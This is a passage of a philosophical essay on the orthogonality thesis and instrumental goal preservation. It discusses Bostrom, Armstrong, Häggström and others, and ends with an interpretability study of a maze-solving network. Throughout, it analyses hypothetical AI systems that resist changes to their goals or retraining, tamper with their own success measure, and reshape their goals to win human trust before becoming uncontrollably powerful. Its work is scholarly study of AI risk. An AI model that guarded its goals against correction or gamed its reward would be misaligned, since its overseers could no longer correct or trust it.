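Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, on which beliefs lead to action only together with a desire. If that theory is right, a machine could believe that human happiness matters more than paperclips and go on making paperclips. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to hold such beliefs, and that they would give it new motives.

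Everitt, Lea and Hutter draw a stronger conclusion in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They cite Hume for the claims that reason is the slave of passion and that nobody can derive a passion rationally. They infer that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks, will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

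This does not follow from the theory of motivation. The conclusion that a goal is pointless is a belief, and the theory does not limit what a machine can believe. It implies only that the belief would not change the machine's behaviour unless the machine also had a suitable desire. To show that no reasoning could correctly lead to this belief, Everitt and colleagues need instrumentalism, or Hume's further view that there are no facts about what is worth wanting. They also move from what an intelligent machine could be like to what it will do.

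Hume's views do not support confident predictions about machines, because he thought that only experience can show what causes what. A machine built differently from people might lose interest in paperclips as soon as it believed they were worthless. Sinhababu's stricter principle also leaves this possibility open, since he presents the principle as a contingent truth. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that a highly intelligent machine could believe that happiness matters more than paperclips and not be moved by the belief, so Hume need not be right about every agent.

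### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves. One is that a machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produced. Someone who thinks moral beliefs move people can accept this, since a person may feel bound to keep a promise but want more strongly to break it. But Bostrom has to assume that judging a goal worthless need not weaken the desire for it, and Nagel's example of the injured stranger gives some reason to doubt this.

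A highly intelligent agent might also never form the motivating beliefs. This suggestion assumes only that a superb planner may never learn what is worth wanting, so it does not depend on a Humean claim about motivation. McDowell could accept it, because he thinks that people may have to become virtuous before they can see certain reasons.

Bostrom also suggests that a system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, even though it steers the world towards a particular outcome. This avoids Hume's psychology, but the system's "goal" would then resemble the disposition of Quinn's radio man. If Quinn is right, such a goal would give the system no reason to make paperclips, though the system might still make them.

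Bostrom can also accept Parfit's view that a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Such a man could still plan brilliantly, and planning is the kind of ability that Bostrom means by intelligence. Bostrom can even allow that some moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, because a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them. His thesis is therefore compatible with the view that the goal of maximising paperclips is contrary to reason. Inferring from the thesis that final goals are immune to rational criticism requires a further premise, which Bostrom does not include.

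### Armstrong's argument that people could build one

Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2012), defends the thesis without relying on Hume. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. For the rest, he argues as follows:

1. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power could pursue more or less any goal.
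2. Such an agent could try to design a smaller agent that had the same goal and could exist in our world.
3. If it could succeed, the smaller agent is possible.
4. So highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal are possible.

Anyone who denies this, Armstrong says, must hold that there is some goal that no efficient real-world agent could have. On that view, a society that tried to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and no method of training or course of evolution could produce one.

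For his ideal agent, Armstrong used AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns about its environment and maximises its reward. A reader objected that AIXI, as its inventor defined it, can pursue only a signal it receives through its senses, so it could not have the goal of making real paperclips. Armstrong accepted the correction, but he also had arguments that did not use AIXI. He argued that people have had very different goals, and that engineers who could copy a human brain in software could copy a person with any of those goals. He also argued that someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Engineers could therefore combine a capable system whose goal was to survive with a simple monitor that threatened to erase it if it made too few paperclips.

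To extend the argument to superintelligence, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a machine that only answers questions and does so accurately. A less intelligent machine whose goal was to make paperclips could ask the oracle what each of its possible plans would lead to, then carry out the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together the two machines would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

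This argument assumes only that a system can predict what will happen without caring what happens, so it does not depend on a Humean claim about people or value. An opponent might reply that the less intelligent machine could also ask the oracle whether paperclips are worth making, but it would have little reason to ask unless it already cared about the answer.

In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, raised a more serious difficulty. He suggested that a machine might be able to improve itself beyond a certain point only if it could solve confusing problems that nobody knows how to formalise, as philosophers try to do. That ability might also lead every such machine to the same final goal. For example, good philosophers tend to avoid arbitrariness, and the best possible philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure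 and avoiding pain is arbitrary. Armstrong answered that nobody knows enough either to rule this out or to call it likely. Another reader asked how avoiding arbitrariness would help a machine get what it already wanted. This is a good question if a machine judges everything by its present goal, but Dai was suggesting that a sufficiently good philosopher would not.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that "intelligence" changes its meaning when people use Bostrom's thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. They set out the argument like this:

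1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

They accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows. The claim that AI would escape human control concerns general intelligence, the ability to do better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them as a result. A machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

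Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would make a machine so dangerous. Existing programs play Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider more than the board and notice, for example, that it could not win if someone turned it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. If a Go program could think broadly enough to plan a bank robbery to bribe its opponent, they see no reason why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

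The comparison with the general is weaker than it looks. She may decide to lose a battle, but she does so to win the war, and nothing in the example leads her to question that aim. Someone can think very broadly about how to achieve a goal without asking whether to pursue it.

Müller and Cannon also consider the reply that no goal is better than any other, so a machine thinking about its final goal would have nothing to discover. This is close to the view that final goals have rational immunity. They complain that people who warn of the danger from AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption.

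Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, deny that a machine which pursued pointless ends efficiently would be intelligent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for the pursuit of a goal one has accepted, and "wisdom" for the ability to question that goal. But a machine that was turning people into paperclips would be just as dangerous if we called it unintelligent. The more important question is whether a machine could plan that well without also being disposed to question and revise its goal.

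### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon list four reasons why a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, have the ability but not use it, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses each possibility in turn. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, defends the view that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

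He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. It would often reflect on its instrumental goals, because this would help it achieve its final goal. He is less sure how often it would reflect on the final goal itself, and suspects that this may depend on how its designers built it. He also denies that a machine could revise its goals and then ignore the new ones, because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve.

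The remaining possibility is that the machine would reflect on its final goal but not revise it, and Häggström thinks this is what would usually happen. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and while it is deciding, it still wants only paperclips. It will therefore ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be its present one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser accepts because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

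The weak point is the claim about which standard the machine would use. Whether paperclips are worth making is a different question from whether keeping the goal would lead to more of them. A machine that could do philosophy could presumably wonder about the first question, as Hubin's Amelia could about her own goal. Häggström must also assume that only the answer to the second would motivate the machine. This Humean assumption about motivation does not follow from the machine's intelligence.

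His answer to the Go example makes a similar assumption. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will not conclude that it is, because the claim is false. Likewise, a machine that cares only about Go can consider whether killing everyone would have "negative utility", other things being equal. Häggström takes "negative utility" to mean, for such a machine, winning fewer games, so the machine will correctly judge the claim false. He recognises that someone who believes in objective value will say he has changed the subject.

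The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, maximising paperclips had never been its final goal, and it had only wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Fehige similarly says that the politician who comes to care about homeless people has discovered an end he already had. On both accounts, reflection cannot change a final goal, because any goal it changed would not count as final. Häggström later admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine could have a final goal that no such discovery would change.

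### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. They can argue against the orthogonality thesis as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. Any agent that learned them would act on them.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent would keep pursuing a goal that conflicted with them.

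Häggström calls the combination of these premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but admits that most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if it were.

Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have to rearrange all matter, including human brains, into whatever form produced the most pleasure. Häggström reports that Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure.

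In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will come to share human values by discovering moral truths. She thinks this will not happen while developers control the systems by force, because autonomous agents would not willingly keep norms that people had used to suppress them. But if learning a moral truth were enough to make an agent act on it, it should not matter how people had used that truth. Her worry makes sense only if an agent could know a moral truth and still refuse to act on it.

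Leonard Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an agent could understand morality without caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and answer every question about what it ought to do, while wanting only paperclips. It would usually have no motive to revise that goal. Dung's summary of the paper gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If his goal changed, he might join the opposing team and make his original team less likely to win.

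The realist can reply with internalism, the view that moral judgements by their nature move the people who make them. Some internalists say only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. But Dung accepts a stronger version for the sake of argument, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it. He thinks that even this version will not help the realist, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. An internalist can admit that a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice with no inclination to follow it, and say that she is not making genuine moral judgements. The internalist can say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong while it turns everyone into paperclips, but Dung observes that this is "not comforting".

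A realist could insist that this machine fails to understand something and so is not fully intelligent. That may be right, but the realist would still have to show that a machine needs this understanding to plan well, and internalism gives no reason to think so. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) also separates the ability to reason about what is right from the intention to do it. Lu would say that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it has both and can reflect critically on its principles.

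Dung still has to explain why people sometimes revise their final goals. He suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. But then Kate's love of surgery would not be a final goal, even though she pursues surgery for its own sake. Alternatively, he suggests, people and machines may differ in whether they revise their final goals. This is more plausible, but if it is right, an argument about machines cannot show that people's final goals are immune to rational criticism.

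### Could a machine become intelligent without learning to care?

The professor who knows ethics but does not care about it presumably became intelligent in the ordinary human way. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the American philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may have a common root. If so, engineers might not be able to remove a system's sensitivity to ethics without seriously damaging its general intelligence.

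Railton starts from the fact that human intelligence is highly social. Babies depend on other people, so they have to learn what those people want and whom they can trust. By nine months they can identify other people's goals from their behaviour, and by three or four they question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even rules set by someone in authority. Adults learn far more by sharing information than they could alone. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

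He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He admits that other manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. But he thinks it is easier to exploit a community that shares knowledge than to build and maintain one.

Railton's hypothesis is reasonable for creatures that have to learn from others of their kind, but it is less clear that it applies to machines. Many copies of a paperclip maximiser could share everything they learned because they all wanted paperclips, without caring about anyone else. To predict people, they would have to understand what people want, but they could understand this without caring about it, as a swindler does with his victims. Railton's hypothesis requires the system also to give weight to other people's goals for their own sake, and it is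 harder to see why good prediction would depend on that.

### What could exist and what training is likely to produce

Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis does not strictly contradict the orthogonality thesis, because Railton is suggesting what intelligent systems will probably be like, not claiming that an intelligent but amoral one is impossible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the first. For example, a chess grandmaster could want to lose every game, but it doesn't follow that many do.

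Armstrong himself expected the range of likely goals to narrow as people learned how to build AI systems. He thought the first superintelligence would probably have either the goals its designers wanted or particular goals that resulted from their mistakes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also limits the thesis, claiming only that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

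Reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a system for certain results and it learns to get more reward, gives Dung some evidence about which goals intelligent systems are likely to have. Engineers can train systems to become very good at obtaining almost any reward they choose. Systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. If the reward determines the goal, then skill and goals vary independently in such systems, much as Bostrom's thesis would suggest. But Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. If only some rewards can, then general intelligence limits which goals a system is likely to have.

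Large language models learn mostly by predicting human writing, and developers then train them further with rewards. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong", since that is what people usually write. If someone asked a model to design a system to maximise paperclip production, Heylighen thinks there is no chance it would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

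He adds that a machine with a single goal would have too many possibilities to consider. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent agent therefore needs a sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks that language models get theirs from the many values in human writing.

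Heylighen is right that no machine could plan by examining every possibility. But programs that play chess and Go overcome the same difficulty by learning which moves tend to lead to a win. They can learn what is relevant to winning without having any other values. His claim that there is no chance of a monstrous plan is also too strong. People write about cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and even if a model learns to predict what decent people would say, decency may not guide what it does after further training.

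Williams's account suggests a difference between a language model and the paperclip maximiser. He thought that people can reason their way out of a goal only if they have some other motivation to reason from. The imagined machine has no other final goal to start from. If engineers gave a language model the goal of maximising paperclips, some of the values it had absorbed from human writing might survive, and the model might be able to reason from them against its new goal.

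## The offer of a pill that changes one's goals: would a rational agent refuse it?

Engineers who gave a language model the goal of maximising paperclips would be replacing goals it already had. Many writers on AI expect a capable enough system to resist such a change if it saw it coming. In their usual illustration, someone offers Mohandas Gandhi, the Indian leader who preached non-violence, a pill that will make him want to kill people. In the version told in *Preference stability*, an article on the website LessWrong, Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now thinks would be bad. He might be content afterwards, but that does not count in the pill's favour.

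The pill example predates the version with Gandhi. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an American writer on the dangers of AI, was discussing a draft of his essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* on a mailing list in June 2006. In the essay, he answers people who think that safe AI is impossible because a powerful system could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He replies that being able to change its motives would not give a system a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

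In October 2010, a LessWrong user called erratio published a post with Gandhi in Yudkowsky's place, though someone may have used Gandhi earlier. The pill in this version makes murder seem acceptable to him and leaves his other values alone. The user asks whether it would be right to force the pill on Gandhi if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. Whether Gandhi himself should want the pill in that case depends on his goal. He may have reason to take it if he wants as few people as possible to die, but he has reason to refuse it if he wants never to kill anybody.

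### The argument for goal preservation

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most rational systems will act to preserve their utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that shows how much the agent prefers it. Bostrom states this argument for goal preservation in terms of final goals. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them.

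Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He includes goal preservation among these and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to keep running, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. The argument for goal preservation applies only to final goals, because a sensible agent revises its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant.

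Suppose that an agent wants only paperclips, and that a pill would make it want only staples. It expects these results:

| | Paperclips made | Staples made |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its goal | 1,000 | 10 |
| It takes the pill | 10 | 1,000 |

The agent foresees that it would be satisfied with 1,000 staples after taking the pill. But it decides by its present goal, which gives staples no value, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and refuses.

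Now suppose that someone offers it 2,000 paperclips for taking the pill. It compares 1,000 with 2,010 and accepts. If it were sure of being paid, it would accept any bribe of more than 990 paperclips. If it thought the briber might cheat, it would accept the offer of 2,000 only if it put the chance of payment above 49.5 per cent. The agent therefore refuses only those changes that it expects to produce less of what it now wants. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the stronger view that an agent fixated on maximising its utility function would never knowingly choose to alter it, but the bribe is a counterexample.

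The calculation also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states of the world at successive times, and *V*₀ is the agent's present way of valuing them, it tries to maximise the expected total of

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

An agent might instead judge each state by whatever goal it will have at the time, and try to maximise

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

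That agent would be indifferent between the two rows of the table, since it would get 1,000 of whatever it wanted either way. It would take a pill that made it want there to be sand in the Sahara, because it could then be satisfied without doing anything. Both agents could be excellent planners, so intelligence alone does not determine which formula an agent follows.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on agents whose intrinsic desires are chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality does bias such agents towards preserving their desires. An agent with this bias could still take the pill if the bribe were good enough.

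### A motive to defend a goal is not immunity from criticism

An agent could have a motive to preserve a goal that reasoning can criticise, and it could lack a motive to preserve one that reasoning cannot criticise. Goal preservation therefore does not imply rational immunity, nor does rational immunity imply goal preservation.

Parfit describes a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If, on Sunday, someone offered him a pill that would make him care about every day equally, before he chose between agony on Tuesday and mild pain on Wednesday, he would refuse it. The pill would lead him to choose the mild pain, which he now minds slightly, over the agony, which he now does not mind at all. By his present standard, that would be slightly worse. Parfit can predict this refusal and still say that the man has no good reason for his indifference.

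Conversely, the agent that accepts 2,000 paperclips has a motive to give up its goal, although it has not learned anything bad about paperclips.

If someone slipped the pill into Gandhi's tea, he would have the same kind of motive to defend his new goal of murder. He would refuse an antidote because he would expect it to lead to fewer murders. His original refusal of the pill therefore cannot be evidence that non-violence is right, since he would defend murder just as firmly after taking it. An agent would have this motive to protect an implanted goal once the goal governed its choices.

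Arguments can change goals, as pills can. If Owen Wingrave's cousin had foreseen that reading his grandfather's letters would put him off soldiering, he would have had a motive not to read them. But avoiding the letters would not have answered anything in them. An agent that protects its goals this way may never discover a mistaken goal that it could have discovered by thinking. The agent must also know which lines of thought to avoid, and it may be hard to foresee where an argument leads without following it.

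### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this and does not press the button. The argument that she is not irrational goes like this:

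1. Instrumental rationality requires people to take the necessary means to the goals they have.
2. On the first day, Marian has the goal of painting the wall, and she paints.
3. On the second day, she does not paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So on neither day does she fail to take a means to a goal she has.
5. So she is not instrumentally irrational in losing her goal.

The same reasoning applies to Gandhi. Before he takes the pill, he opposes murder and murders nobody. Afterwards, he murders people, but preventing murder is no longer his goal, and instrumental rationality does not require anyone to pursue past goals.

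Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Gandhi may well fail at ends-rationality if he takes the pill, because there are excellent reasons not to want people dead. But ends-rationality can also lead an agent to change its goals, since an agent that looked for reasons to make paperclips might find none. Those who predict that a superintelligent AI would protect its goals usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, so they do not assume that the AI would choose its ends for good reasons. They therefore need an argument from means-rationality alone, and Southan and colleagues think no such argument works.

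This helps explain why the Gandhi story is so persuasive. Readers already think that murder is wrong, so they think he ought to refuse the pill, whatever instrumental rationality requires. A person might also have a self-interested reason to refuse a change of goals that would make her unhappy. An AI with no well-being and no moral beliefs has neither reason, but Bostrom's thesis is supposed to apply to it too. It is much less obvious that Marian ought to press the button if nobody would be better off with a blue wall.

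### When does the mistake happen?

The natural objection is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows that pressing the button is necessary for that.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will later lack the means to one's end. Marian would be irrational to throw her only brush into the river on the first evening if she expected to want it the next morning. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian loses her goal, she leaves the wall unfinished only once she no longer wants to finish it, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

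Critics reply that means-irrationality consists in refusing the necessary means, not in failing to achieve the goal. This seems right. The man who sits singing in the burning hotel is irrational before the fire reaches him, and would have been just as irrational if firefighters had carried him out alive. Likewise, Marian is already doing something wrong on the first day, before anyone can tell whether the wall will be finished.

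Broome's version of the means-end requirement helps show how far the objection goes. Marian intends the wall to be blue, believes this will happen only if she presses the button, and believes she will press it only if she now intends to. As long as all this is true, she is incoherent if she does not intend to press it. On the wide-scope reading, she could also become coherent by giving up her goal at once. Southan and colleagues are therefore right about someone who simply drops a goal, like the woman who abandons her trip to Alaska. But Marian still wants the wall to be blue while she refuses the button. Gandhi would make the same mistake if he swallowed the pill while still intending to prevent murders.

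Another objection concerns what it is to have a goal. Many people who work on AI think of a goal as whatever makes a system choose actions that it expects to bring about a certain result. A system with the goal of making paperclips compares its options by how many paperclips each would produce. Abandoning the goal is one of these options, and the system will reject it because it would lead to fewer paperclips. On this view, the goal still guides the system when it makes the decision, whether or not it would afterwards.

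Southan and colleagues reply that they are not predicting what any agent will do. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. They deny only that an agent must be irrational if it gives up its goal. They also understand goals more broadly, as ends that an agent intends to bring about, and an agent might intend an end without caring about it the way Gandhi cares about murder. Engineers may build AI systems that judge the whole future by their present goals, but such systems would resist being changed because of their design, not simply because they were rational.

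People who worry about AI can accept this answer and keep most of their argument. Bostrom says that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its goals and that many agents are likely to do so, which can be true even if rationality does not require it. A system that follows the formula with *V*₀ throughout will refuse the pill, whether or not accepting it would be irrational. Engineers also have good reason to build systems that come close to following that formula, because a system meant to manage a month-long project is of little use if it would readily let its goal change before the project is finished.

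Still, Southan and colleagues have corrected the mistake of arguing that any superintelligent agent would defend its goals because it would be rational. If they are right that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, that argument fails, and predictions about goal preservation have to rest on evidence about how particular systems choose.

### Short-sighted goals and goals about goals

The calculation about staples changes if the agent cares only about the near future. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible today, and it will make ten today whether or not it takes the pill. The other 990 would come later, so they do not count, and it has no reason to refuse. It also has no reason to accept, but it would take the pill if offered even one extra paperclip today.

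Planning only slightly further ahead usually restores the motive to refuse, because the agent can see that its actions after taking the pill will not serve its present goal. It lacks this motive if the pill would not change those actions. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone loses nothing by dropping the condition about killing, provided that killing people would never help it make paperclips. But if the agent is wrong about that, people may die.

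Some goals are about the agent's own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. It would take a pill that made it compassionate, because it already wants to be. Bostrom also thinks that an agent might discard part of its goal to save memory. For example, an agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof either way, it can delete the half that no longer applies.

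People often accept changes to their goals. Bostrom's example is someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to be someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it. Both explanations fit his theory, since the change serves something she wants now. But she may have no such goal and simply not mind that she will care about different things in ten years. If so, she does not judge her whole future by her present goals, and few people would call her irrational for that.

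Another apparent exception is an AI that tampers with its own measure of success. Suppose engineers want a system to make paperclips, and it records its progress as a number in its memory. When it discovers that it can raise the number directly, it stops making paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, say that this system has not changed its goal, because it wanted a high number all along and the engineers were wrong about what it wanted. This may often be right. But if every case in which a system seems to abandon its goal is explained this way, no behaviour could count as evidence against goal preservation. Häggström's answer to Lindenfors had the same weakness.

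### When others reward a change of goals

Omohundro himself thought that a system might change its utility function to improve its dealings with others. For example, it might make itself want revenge even when taking it would leave the system much worse off, and let its enemies see this so that they would be afraid to attack.

Miller and colleagues develop this idea with a game between an AI and a woman called Alice, to which we can add some numbers. If Alice helps the AI, it can make 1,000 paperclips, and if she doesn't, it can make 300. The AI promises her a reward, which would leave it with 100 fewer paperclips. But once she has helped, it will do better by keeping the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AI makes only 300. If it visibly changed itself so that it also wanted to keep its promises, Alice would help, and it would make 900 paperclips after rewarding her.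 The AI changes itself because 900 is better than 300 by its present goal.

Miller and colleagues explain that this works only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can see at least part of what it wants. A reputation for honesty might work instead if the AI expected to deal with Alice often. But a reputation is less reassuring when an agent can rewrite its own goals. Such an agent could cheat Alice and then win back other people's trust by visibly making itself honest, so it would have less to lose by cheating.

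Philosophers discussed similar cases before they had AI in mind. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh considers situations in which others treat an agent well only if it is not simply trying to satisfy its present preferences. David Gauthier thought that the agent should then adopt a disposition to restrain itself, and that it would be rational to act on this disposition even when doing so did not best satisfy its preferences. MacIntosh proposes that the agent revise its preferences instead. On Gauthier's solution, the AI could keep its promise to Alice while still wanting only paperclips, so it might not need to change its final goal. That would depend on whether Alice was more willing to trust an AI that restrained itself or one that had changed its goal.

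If the AI does change its goal, goal preservation helps the change last. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers will turn it off. To reassure them, it makes itself care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, and later about the rest of humanity too. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It even searches its code for any mechanism its earlier self may have hidden there to change it back.

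### How the surroundings matter

How much an agent would change its goals depends on how much it needs others. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason of this kind to change its goals. With a few rivals strong enough to matter, it would probably make some changes. If it had many equally capable rivals and would be destroyed if it did slightly worse than they did, it might give up almost everything it originally wanted. Each AI could gain a small advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever made others treat it well. In the end, the survivors would all have nearly the same goals. Häggström's bargain over the mountain of paperclips is a simpler case, in which one stronger machine imposes the terms.

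This is consistent with the claim that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, since in some surroundings it would have no reason to change its goal. But it does make an agent's later goals harder to predict from its first ones.

It is also harder to say whether a long series of changes serves the original goal. In *The tale of Gandhi and the devil*, an elderly Gandhi considers selling the devil a fifth of his goodness. He thinks the money could do a lot of good and doubts that the loss would make him actively evil, so the sale may be sensible by his present values. But if the devil comes back the next day, a slightly worse man will consider the next offer, and he may ask less for another fifth and spend less of the money on other people. Each sale might look worthwhile to the man who made it, although the Gandhi who made the first would have refused the whole series. If he sees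 this coming, he has to count the later losses of goodness against the first sale, unless he can stop himself from selling again.

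## A maze-solving network and a language model: can an edited system reason its way out of its goal?

Gandhi can refuse the pill because somebody offers it to him. Engineers who retrain or edit an AI system do not have to offer it anything, and it will have the new goal before it has any chance to think about it. An implanted goal is a final goal that enters a system in this way, and not through the system's own reasoning. The argument that a system could not reason its way out of such a goal goes like this:

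1. Reasoning can remove a final goal only by exposing a false belief on which the goal rests, or by drawing on another motive that counts against it.
2. An implanted goal rests on no false belief, because engineers put it there directly.
3. No other motive in the system counts against an implanted goal.
4. So a system cannot reason its way out of an implanted goal.

Each premise may be false. Parfit would deny that reasoning needs a false belief or another motive to work with, since he thinks anyone can see that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Williams would accept that premise, because he thinks even imagination changes what people want only by engaging something they already care about. An implanted goal may rest on a false belief if the engineers produced it by giving the system beliefs. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, a system that had other goals before the change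 may still have them afterwards.

The conclusion could also be true for an uninteresting reason, if the system cannot reason about goals at all.

### The network and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a system of this simple kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Other researchers had trained the system, a neural network, to find a piece of cheese in mazes on a grid. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

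Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. They used three distances to predict which way the network would go. These were the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, the number of steps between the two, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances, and that seeing the cheese nearby helps to activate the goal of reaching it.

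They then looked for where the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 layers, represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, activations were high wherever the cheese was. To check whether these channels affected the network's choices, the researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the parting square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to influence the network mainly by carrying the cheese's location.

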